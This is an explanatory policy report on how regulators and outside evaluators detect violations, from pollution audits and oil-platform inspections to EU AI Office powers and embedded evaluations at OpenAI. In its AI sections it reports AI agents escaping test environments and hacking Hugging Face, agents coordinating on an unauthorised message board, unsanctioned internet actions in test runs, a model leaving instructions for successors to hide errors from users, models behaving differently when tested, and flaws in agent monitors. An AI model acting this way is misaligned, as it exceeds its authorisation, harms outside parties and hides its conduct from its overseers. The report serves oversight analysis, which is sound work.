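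Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Across all the pollutants, such false reports made up about 29 percent of readings under the old system, so the reform cut them to roughly 6 percent. Auditors who worked at plants in both groups reported more truthfully at those under the new rules, so a lack of skill or equipment cannot explain much of the earlier misreporting.

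The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, where a standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary between plants. The plants with the highest emissions made the largest reductions. This makes sense because the Board reserved its severe penalties for extreme violators, so accurate readings put those plants at the greatest risk. Extra inspections by the Board's own staff, which the same researchers tested in Gujarat and described in 2018, had much less effect.

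Because the changes came as a package, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the new source of pay or the repeat measurements. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part might get much less. The package also required people to run the central pool and measure emissions a second time. The Board could already punish violators, and honest reports would give a plant less reason to clean up if its regulator had no such power.

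### A second inspector on the oil platform

Government inspectors do not rely on the company they inspect for pay, but they still face pressure from it. Evidence comes from the Gulf of Mexico, where about 55 federal inspectors had to visit more than 3,000 offshore oil and gas platforms at least once a year. Most went alone or in pairs. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, studied whether larger teams issue different sanctions.

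The regulator might send more people to platforms it expects to be unsafe, so the researchers relied on the weather instead of simply comparing large and small teams. Inspectors travel by helicopter, and they usually pick the day's platforms at the office, before they know the flying conditions. If high winds then close one part of a district, inspectors who were due to go there join colleagues on flights to the open part. The researchers used differences in wind speed across a large Texan district to predict team size in 2,008 inspections between 2003 and 2010.

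Inspectors who find a violation can issue a warning, order the operator to switch off a piece of equipment, or stop all production on the platform. A full shutdown can cost a large platform more than $900,000 a day. With the weather method, an extra inspector added about one full shutdown for every four inspections. A lone inspector ordered one in about 50 inspections. The method showed no clear change in the milder sanctions.

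The evidence that larger teams order more shutdowns is much stronger than the evidence on how many more they order. The statistical range for the effect runs from about 0.02 to 0.48, and a direct comparison of teams, adjusted for the type of platform, gives only 0.03. Some of the gap between the estimates may be because windy days often produced teams of three, and the third inspector seemed to make more difference than the second. When Muehlenbachs and colleagues adjusted for this, the direct estimate rose only to about 0.05.

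Three things could plausibly explain the effect. First, inspectors can share the work. On a platform, one can read the records while another watches the operator test the safety valves, so a team sees more in the same time. Second, an inspector under social pressure may find it easier to order a shutdown with a colleague standing by. Platform staff have made remarks to inspectors such as "there goes my bonus". Third, collusion is harder with a team, because a company would have to win over every member. A government investigation found that companies had offered inspectors gifts and jobs, and that one inspector had negotiated for a job with a company while he was inspecting its platforms.

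If inspectors only shared the work, sanctions of every kind should increase. Only shutdowns clearly rose, which seems to favour the other two explanations, but the estimates for milder sanctions were too imprecise to rule out a rise in those too. A hurried inspector might also concentrate on small, easy faults and leave the serious ones. If so, a colleague's help would lead to more severe sanctions without any pressure or corruption.

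The evidence on familiarity is more informative. *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2013), an earlier version of the study, examines the closure of an inspection office in 2003. Inspectors who knew the platforms less well then took over some of the visits, and sanctions became stricter relative to those in other districts. If knowing a platform mainly helped inspectors spot its faults, the newcomers should have issued fewer sanctions. The result suggests that a closer relationship made inspectors more lenient.

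Inspectors may be lenient towards a familiar crew out of sympathy, to avoid an argument or in the hope of a job. The researchers had no information on where inspectors worked before or afterwards, so they could not tell social pressure from collusion. The difference matters for policy because better pay or a ban on moving to the industry might stop an inspector from trading leniency for a job, but would do little to deter one who feels sorry for a worker.

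It is also unclear whether the stricter sanctions made the platforms safer. With the weather method, an extra inspector was associated with 0.12 fewer reported incidents, such as spills, fires and injuries, over the following year. The average number of incidents was only 0.11, and the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero or an increase. Operators report these incidents themselves, and stricter inspection may make them report more.

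Muehlenbachs and colleagues suggest that a regulator with a fixed staff could send larger teams on fewer inspections. If a second inspector adds 0.25 shutdowns, this is clearly worthwhile, since the same person working alone would order only 0.02. At the lower estimate of 0.03, the gain is small, and some platforms would go longer without a visit. Rotating inspectors between platforms would take far fewer resources. It would keep inspectors from getting to know any one crew too well, though it would not help them share work.

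## What can AI regulators detect with their present staff and powers?

The European Commission's AI Office can order a company to open its most advanced model to outside testers, but in July 2026 only about 70 of its staff worked on compliance and AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, but no law requires companies to show it their models. The best evidence of how much an AI regulator can miss comes from New York City's law on automated hiring tools. A state auditor checked companies the city had already reviewed and found far more possible violations than the city had.

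### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many different tasks. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also report serious incidents and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or loss of human control. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

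Before that date, the office depended on what companies offered. *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access, while the Commission and Anthropic had met four or five times but had not yet discussed access.

The office still prefers to begin informally. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice and reserves its formal powers for when these are not enough.

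The office's mildest formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91* of the Act (European Commission online edition), it may ask for the documentation a provider has to keep, or for anything else it needs to judge compliance. In the request, the office must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider "shall supply" the information.

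If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

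The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), for access to the computers that host it, and for the means to inspect and change its internal state while they use it. They may have every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Like an inspection without notice, this limits the company's chance to prepare, because it could otherwise read the evaluators' questions and prepare the model for the next round.

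Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Act sets the same ceiling for companies that break the rules and for those that ignore a request or refuse access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a ceiling of 1 percent for the second group.

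Because the ceilings are equal, a company cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing access. It might still prefer to refuse if it expected an evaluation to lead to a recall as well as a fine. The Commission can partly counter this in urgent cases by keeping a model off the European market before opening proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of an infringement. The IAEA has no comparable power over a state that refuses inspection.

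### Where the powers stop

In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, while OpenAI was testing the models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests.

The AI Act may not cover such tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some legal experts think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told the site that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Companies may well contest this interpretation in court.

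Even under the Commission's interpretation, coverage begins only after something has gone wrong. The office will learn of dangerous failures in internal tests only from the company, the victims or the press, however many evaluators it has.

The office gets some warning, because providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This works like a state's declaration of its nuclear plants. A company that fails to notify can hardly hide a model it sells in Europe, since anyone can buy access to it, but it could hide one that only its own engineers use.

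The Act also has a gap in its physical inspection powers. According to the lawyers' guide published by Mondaq, the office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI *systems*, such as finished products built on the same company's model. Articles 91 to 93, which cover the underlying *models*, mention neither power. AP reported in July that the Commission may interview AI companies' staff, but did not make this distinction. The gap may be smaller in practice because many leading developers also sell chatbots built on their own models, and investigating a chatbot could bring inspectors into the same offices.

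### How many people does the AI Office have?

Published figures for the office's safety staff range from 36 to more than 40, mostly because they come from different dates and describe different teams.

In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the whole office had more than 125 people. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave higher figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Two more counts appeared in the last week of July 2026, one in Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* and one from a Commission official whom Soares interviewed.

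| When | Whole office | AI safety team | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | over 125 | – | Transformer |
| Before August 2026 | over 140 | over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | – | 36 | Stan |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 | Soares |

The three figures for the safety team probably describe the same unit. People may have left between the counts, or one count may have included staff on loan or vacant posts. The official also told Soares that a separate regulation and compliance team has 34 people. This probably explains why Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, said that only about 35 people work on enforcement. Together the two teams have 72 people, about half of the office.

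The number 38 also refers to the additional posts the Commission has proposed for the office's new enforcement tasks. AP described the office as already expanding by that number, but Soares reports that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, so they should not count as present capacity.

The office has missed a staffing target before. In autumn 2025 it planned to hire 35 more people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to at least 160, but it had 145 in July 2026. Transformer gives several reasons. Recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at top AI companies can earn millions. Applicants must be EU citizens, there is pressure to balance nationalities, and hiring takes so many months that some candidates accept other jobs. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025.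 Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, held the post by August 2026.

### Would 160 supervisors be enough?

Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. This is much more ambitious than the earlier plan for 160 people across the whole office. If all 38 proposed posts went to the compliance and safety teams, the teams would have 110 people, 50 fewer than Pour Demain recommended. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in those two teams.

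The 72 people in the two teams provide roughly 15,800 person-days a year, assuming each works 220 days. IAEA inspectors spent nearly as many days in the field in 2023, but they had more than 1,300 places to verify, while the AI Office has a few dozen companies and so has far more time for each. This comparison overstates the AI Office's advantage, because the IAEA figure leaves out analysts at headquarters, whereas the 15,800 days have to cover everything the office does, including guidelines, meetings and legal work.

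Suppose the office wants to test every important model itself, and the leading companies together release 20 such models a year. If the safety team's 38 people did nothing else all year, they could give each model about 418 person-days, or five people for four months, which is enough for a serious examination. With half their time free for testing, they could examine ten models that thoroughly, or spend half as long on each of the 20. Touzet's advice to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models follows from this kind of arithmetic.

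The workload is also growing. Christoph notes that a package of amendments, then under negotiation, would give the office sole supervision of many AI systems built on their provider's own model and of systems in very large online platforms. The amended law took effect in July 2026. As in the sampling model, a wider mandate helps little if the same few people have to cover it.

Outside experts could make up some of the shortage. The Act allows the Commission to appoint them, and its scientific panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But when it appoints an evaluator, the Commission has to consider any contracts the person has had with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people who can test the most advanced models learned how by working for the companies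 that make them, so the rule shrinks a pool of experts that Christoph already considers small. The rule is probably still justified, given how pollution auditors in Gujarat reported when the plants chose and paid them.

### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but on 26 August Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies had received them.

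The better reading of the law is that the companies had to answer, although Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title raises doubt because, for the AI systems it supervises, the office can choose between a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, and a request by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models. It obliges the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if the provider does not. Mondaq accordingly calls the requests legally binding.

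One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, the use of independent evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Those companies were asked for the summary and an account of how they comply with copyright law.

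An official can find a company that has published no summary by looking at its website. One person could check 30 companies in a week with little chance of overlooking a missing document. Checking whether a published summary is complete, or whether a company's safety tests were any good, takes specialists and access to the data or the model. The office has so far shown only that it can find missing summaries.

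### The questions about incidents

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about models that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

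Self-reporting worked in part. Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Virkkunen said in November that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

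A developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. If it notices 70 percent of its incidents and reports 90 percent of those, the regulator hears of 63 percent. Stricter fines for not reporting could raise this to 70 percent at most. Going higher would require the developer to monitor its agents better or the regulator to examine the records itself. Better monitoring is probably cheaper, so the office's questions about it are well chosen.

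The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies, which may bring in some of the missing cases.

### Has the office evaluated a model?

The office has not publicly indicated that it has begun an evaluation under Article 92, though it could have done so quietly, since the article does not require an announcement. The measures that Punto Informatico describes as an "investigation" into OpenAI and Anthropic are requests for information. In early November, eleven weeks after the first requests, Virkkunen said that the office was still analysing the answers and spoke of investigations as a possible next step. Later that month, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines.

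The delay may have legal reasons. The office can evaluate a model for compliance only after finding that the information it has is insufficient, and it can hardly do this before reading the answers. It could move faster by investigating a systemic risk, and an alert from the scientific panel would give it a strong reason to do so. An evaluation could also show whether a company's written claims are true. This matters because the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers themselves declare, as the letter to EU leaders points out.

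Staff shortages and political caution could slow the office too. US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law. But a slow start is also normal. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the EU's Digital Services Act taking effect, and Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the office has still not evaluated any model by the end of 2027, a lack of capacity or will becomes a more likely explanation than a normal slow start.

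### The UK institute: capacity without a mandate

Britain hired technical staff before it had any law for them to enforce. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. Transformer's figures allow a rough comparison with the EU office.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 145 (July 2026) | about 250 (August 2025) |
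| Specialists | 38 in the AI safety team | about 90 technical staff |
| Funding reported by Transformer | €46.5 million | £100 million at the start |
| Can demand access to a model | Yes | No |
| Can fine a company | Yes | No |

The rows on staff are not fully comparable, because some of the EU's compliance team may also have technical backgrounds. But the British advantage is large, partly because the institute has freedom that regulators rarely have. It can pay more than the civil service normally does and can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. Its staff also do not have to write guidelines or prepare cases, so they can spend more time on tests.

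In August 2026 the institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent of runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 5 to 14 percent. The rate describes those models in those tests and can't be applied to ordinary use.

This detection took skill, since the testers had to notice 19 actions among everything the models did in 122 runs, but they did not detect a legal violation. An "unsanctioned" action here is one the testers had not authorised, and no British law makes a developer responsible for preventing such actions. In the chain from a violation to a report, the institute came across the evidence and recognised it, but there was no legal duty to judge it against and no body with the power to act on it. The developer can still fix the problem and may welcome the information.

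If the model were on the EU market, the same result could matter legally, because a high rate of unauthorised actions would raise doubts about whether its provider had properly assessed and reduced the risk of losing control. The AI Office could use the British finding as a tip, send the provider an Article 91 request and, if the answers were poor, evaluate the model. The two bodies already have a basis for cooperation, since both belong to an international network that develops shared evaluation methods, but whether the institute could share the finding would depend on what it had promised the company about confidentiality.

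Without a mandate, the institute's coverage also depends on companies' willingness to submit their models. Suppose its tests detect a certain dangerous flaw in 80 percent of the models that have it, but companies submit only half of those models. The institute would then find 40 percent of the flawed models. An office with full legal access and weaker tests, which detect the flaw half the time, would find 50 percent. If companies submitted every model, the institute would find 80 percent. Voluntary testing is therefore most useful when companies have little to hide or much to gain from a good result, and least dependable when a company suspects that its model would fail.

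### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1,500.

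The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

This comes close to the independent re-check described at the start, because both reviews covered the same companies under the same law. The comptroller's staff audit public agencies and cannot enforce the law against employers, so wider powers are not a plausible explanation for the difference. The auditors must have looked harder, known better what to look for or applied a stricter standard. If all 17 cases were real violations and included the one that the department found, the department detected about 6 percent of them. If only half were real, it detected about 12 percent.

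Both percentages are rough. The auditors counted possible violations, not companies, so one employer may account for several. Some companies may also have changed their websites between the two reviews. But a great many of the possible violations would have to be false alarms to close the gap of 17 to 1.

The department also relied on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in two years. That low number is weak evidence of good compliance. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's telephone hotline, about three quarters of the calls never reached the right office. Applicants also seldom know that software has rejected them, so most would have had no reason to call.

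The department could have found much more with the same powers and better checks, but it could not have found everything by reviewing websites, because the law makes violations hard to recognise. The law applies only if the tool replaces an employer's own judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. In early 2024, researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found audit results on the websites of only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many did not use such a tool or believed that theirs was exempt. To find out, an inspector would have to see how each employer makes its hiring decisions.

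The lesson also applies to the AI Office's simpler tasks, because a careful official can spot a missing summary of training data from public information, just as they can a missing bias audit. It applies less well to model safety, where the evidence is inside the company and there are only a few providers to watch.

### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also publish the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

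New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety procedures and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee these developers.

Small penalties make detection more important. Suppose a developer would save $10 million by skipping a safety measure it promised in its own framework. With a penalty of $1 million, the inspection game's threshold for deterrence is a detection probability of 10/11, or 91 percent. If the developer has a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million and the threshold is 10/610, or less than 2 percent. Actual fines are usually well below the maximum, and a developer also risks its reputation, but the difference is so large that a state with small penalties would need much better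 detection than the AI Office to deter the same violation.

California gave the work to its emergency office, which mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes and is unlikely to be able to detect violations. Officials there can record whether a report arrived on time, but SB 53 gives them no power to inspect the model and test whether the report is accurate. New York's choice, the Department of Financial Services, is more promising because it has long experience of examining reluctant companies. However, its bank examiners do not know how to test an AI model. To hire people who do, its new office will have to compete with the companies it oversees, the AI Office in Brussels and the institute in London.

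## What can outside evaluators detect inside AI companies?

Few people outside the companies that build the most advanced AI models know how to test them. Many of those who do work for small research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which have no legal mandate. Their staff may see only what a contract with the company allows, and the company can decline to sign one. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four such organisations, whose staff will work inside the company as assessors. By early December one of the four had publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed its access.

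### What each level of access allows

Until recently, AI companies called in outside reviewers only shortly before a model's launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Such reviewers typically give the model questions and tasks and study its answers. An evaluator inside the company may also have access to versions of the model saved during training, the training data, the records of systems that monitor AI agents, internal documents and staff. The commitments in the table are invented but typical.

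| Access | A commitment the evaluator could check | One that needs other access |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a finished model | The model refuses to help with cyberattacks | The company did not train the model to pass a particular safety test |
| Internal versions and training data | The company did not train the model to pass a particular safety test | Staff use the model only with monitoring switched on |
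| Monitoring records | Staff investigate every alert within a day | The monitoring covers every agent |
| Internal documents | Senior managers approve a risk assessment before each release | The tests behind the assessment were sound |
| Conversations with staff | Employees can raise safety concerns without punishment | The model misbehaves in fewer than one task in a thousand |

Querying a model is of limited use if the evaluator has the wrong version. OpenAI said the launch version of GPT-5.5 blocked all the serious cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's refusals) that testers had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test that version, so the public had to rely on the company's claim.

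To evaluate a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final version and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. It also received the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. An evaluator can compare the two versions to estimate how much of the model's good behaviour depends on the safeguards. The reasoning may also reveal that the model has recognised a test, which matters because models can behave differently when they know they are being tested, as Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier joint research.

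Training records can reveal behaviour that is hard to find by questioning the finished model. In July 2026 Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for "scheming", meaning covert action against its developers' intentions, and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models (Apollo Research's *Scheming research*). OpenAI has also reported that during training the model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). The two findings are compatible because Apollo's was relative to other models. An evaluator would be far more likely to notice such instructions in the training records than in a conversation with the released model.

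Evaluators can also use training data to judge whether a good test result is meaningful. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another group that tests AI models, gives the example of testing whether a model resists being shut down. Only someone who can see the training data can tell whether the company trained the model to do well on that test.

Monitoring records cover what agents do in ordinary work, but they can have gaps that documents and conversations help evaluators find. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, the evaluator could check the logs for that week. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

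### Two investigations in the summer of 2026

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate after its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July. Two came from METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. That is at most 18 person-days, compared with up to 315 for the IAEA's first mission to Iraq in 1991.

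In its August report on the incident, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could examine the damage to its own systems, but an outsider could hardly have learned how the agents had organised themselves without OpenAI's internal records.

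Three people could not read all the material. If they had split the 70,000 messages and files between them and worked eight-hour days on site, each would have had about seven seconds per item. So they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also admitted that researchers lack good methods for understanding what many AI agents do when they work together.

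These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A researcher can check the number of participating agents against the logs with a simple program, but the finding about why the agents attacked is less certain because it depends on interpreting their messages.

METR and Redwood also ran a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, with one researcher each. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and talked to some of the technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, at least one of which could have left gaps in the monitoring system's records. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards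 in use, but the evaluators had not verified this.

The pilot took 32 person-days if both researchers worked every weekday. It is strong evidence that a tiny team can find serious faults when it can read the code. Its question also suited a small team, because one working example is enough to prove that a monitor has a flaw, though even a long search cannot prove that it has none.

The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators were not allowed to disclose the redactions.

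### The agreements of November 2026

Anthropic was the first to pledge to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. OpenAI also said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

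OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models. Under the agreements made a year later, assessors will also examine how OpenAI trains, tests and monitors its models.

The terms below come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's descriptions of the work with METR and Goodfire, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length. A dash means that the quoted terms do not cover the point.

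| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 6 people | – | – | – |
| Duration | 4 months | – | 6 weeks, from early December | – |
| Scope | Whether models try to undermine safety controls on themselves or their successors | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
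| Access | Relevant code, training data, training results and intermediate versions | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Contact with employees | People OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
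| Publication | Two reports, with redactions | Findings, with redactions | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Lessons as the work proceeds |

METR will be able to set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control, so the other 79 could be an important source of evidence.

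Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo has to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. OpenAI can decline, but Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

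Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot and will publish which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report. The public version will leave out every result on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if the worst behaviour appears in one of those models, Transluce will report it to the committee but not to the public.

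### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says that its access is "not comparable to" that of an employee. Critics point out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Von Arx says that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to thezvi, the main purpose of an embedded evaluator is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and none of the four projects does this.

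OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says the assessors will have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The reply about standards is only partly convincing, because OpenAI did not need an industry standard to give evaluators what Altman had promised. Some guidance also exists already. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommended ways to design outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' minimum working conditions, and Transluce will document its own working conditions against it. These texts may not settle every question about working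 inside a company.

The claim that access will deepen has better evidence behind it. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Under the agreements with Apollo and Transluce, OpenAI can redact confidential material, but both organisations are allowed to tell readers how the redactions affect their conclusions. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

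The December dispute between Apollo and OpenAI suggests the opposite. Apollo had planned to examine training, evaluations, internal use and whether harmful reasoning would be detectable. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

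The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot easily judge whose reading is correct. But they know about the disagreement because Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. The summer pilot's rules barred evaluators from even disclosing redactions, so a similar dispute under those rules might have stayed private.

Less is known about what Anthropic has done since its pledge. In November, TecnoAndroid described OpenAI as apparently the first company to put the idea of embedded evaluators into practice, which implies that Anthropic had no comparable programme running by then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published a second essay on slowing AI development. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, the essay proposes five elements of AI legislation and describes steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards them. Such steps could include outside evaluation,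 but outsiders can judge an embedded programme only if they know who the evaluators are and what they are allowed to see.

### Who pays and appoints the evaluators?

OpenAI chose all four organisations. It also reviews each Transluce staff member who will work on site, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such checks are reasonable because AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, but the checks also let OpenAI keep out a critic.

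Transluce is not accepting payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. The trial in Gujarat removed the same financial tie by paying pollution auditors from an independent source, but it also assigned them to plants at random. OpenAI still decides which organisations to invite back, so an assessor hoping for broader access in 2027 may hesitate to publish a harsh report in January.

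Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is closer to a supplier. OpenAI's researchers will use its results to improve their models, and the newsletter thezvi comments that the arrangement looks much like contract work. It also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it will provide less independent evidence about the company's conduct than an assessment written for the public.

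### The dismissal of three safety researchers

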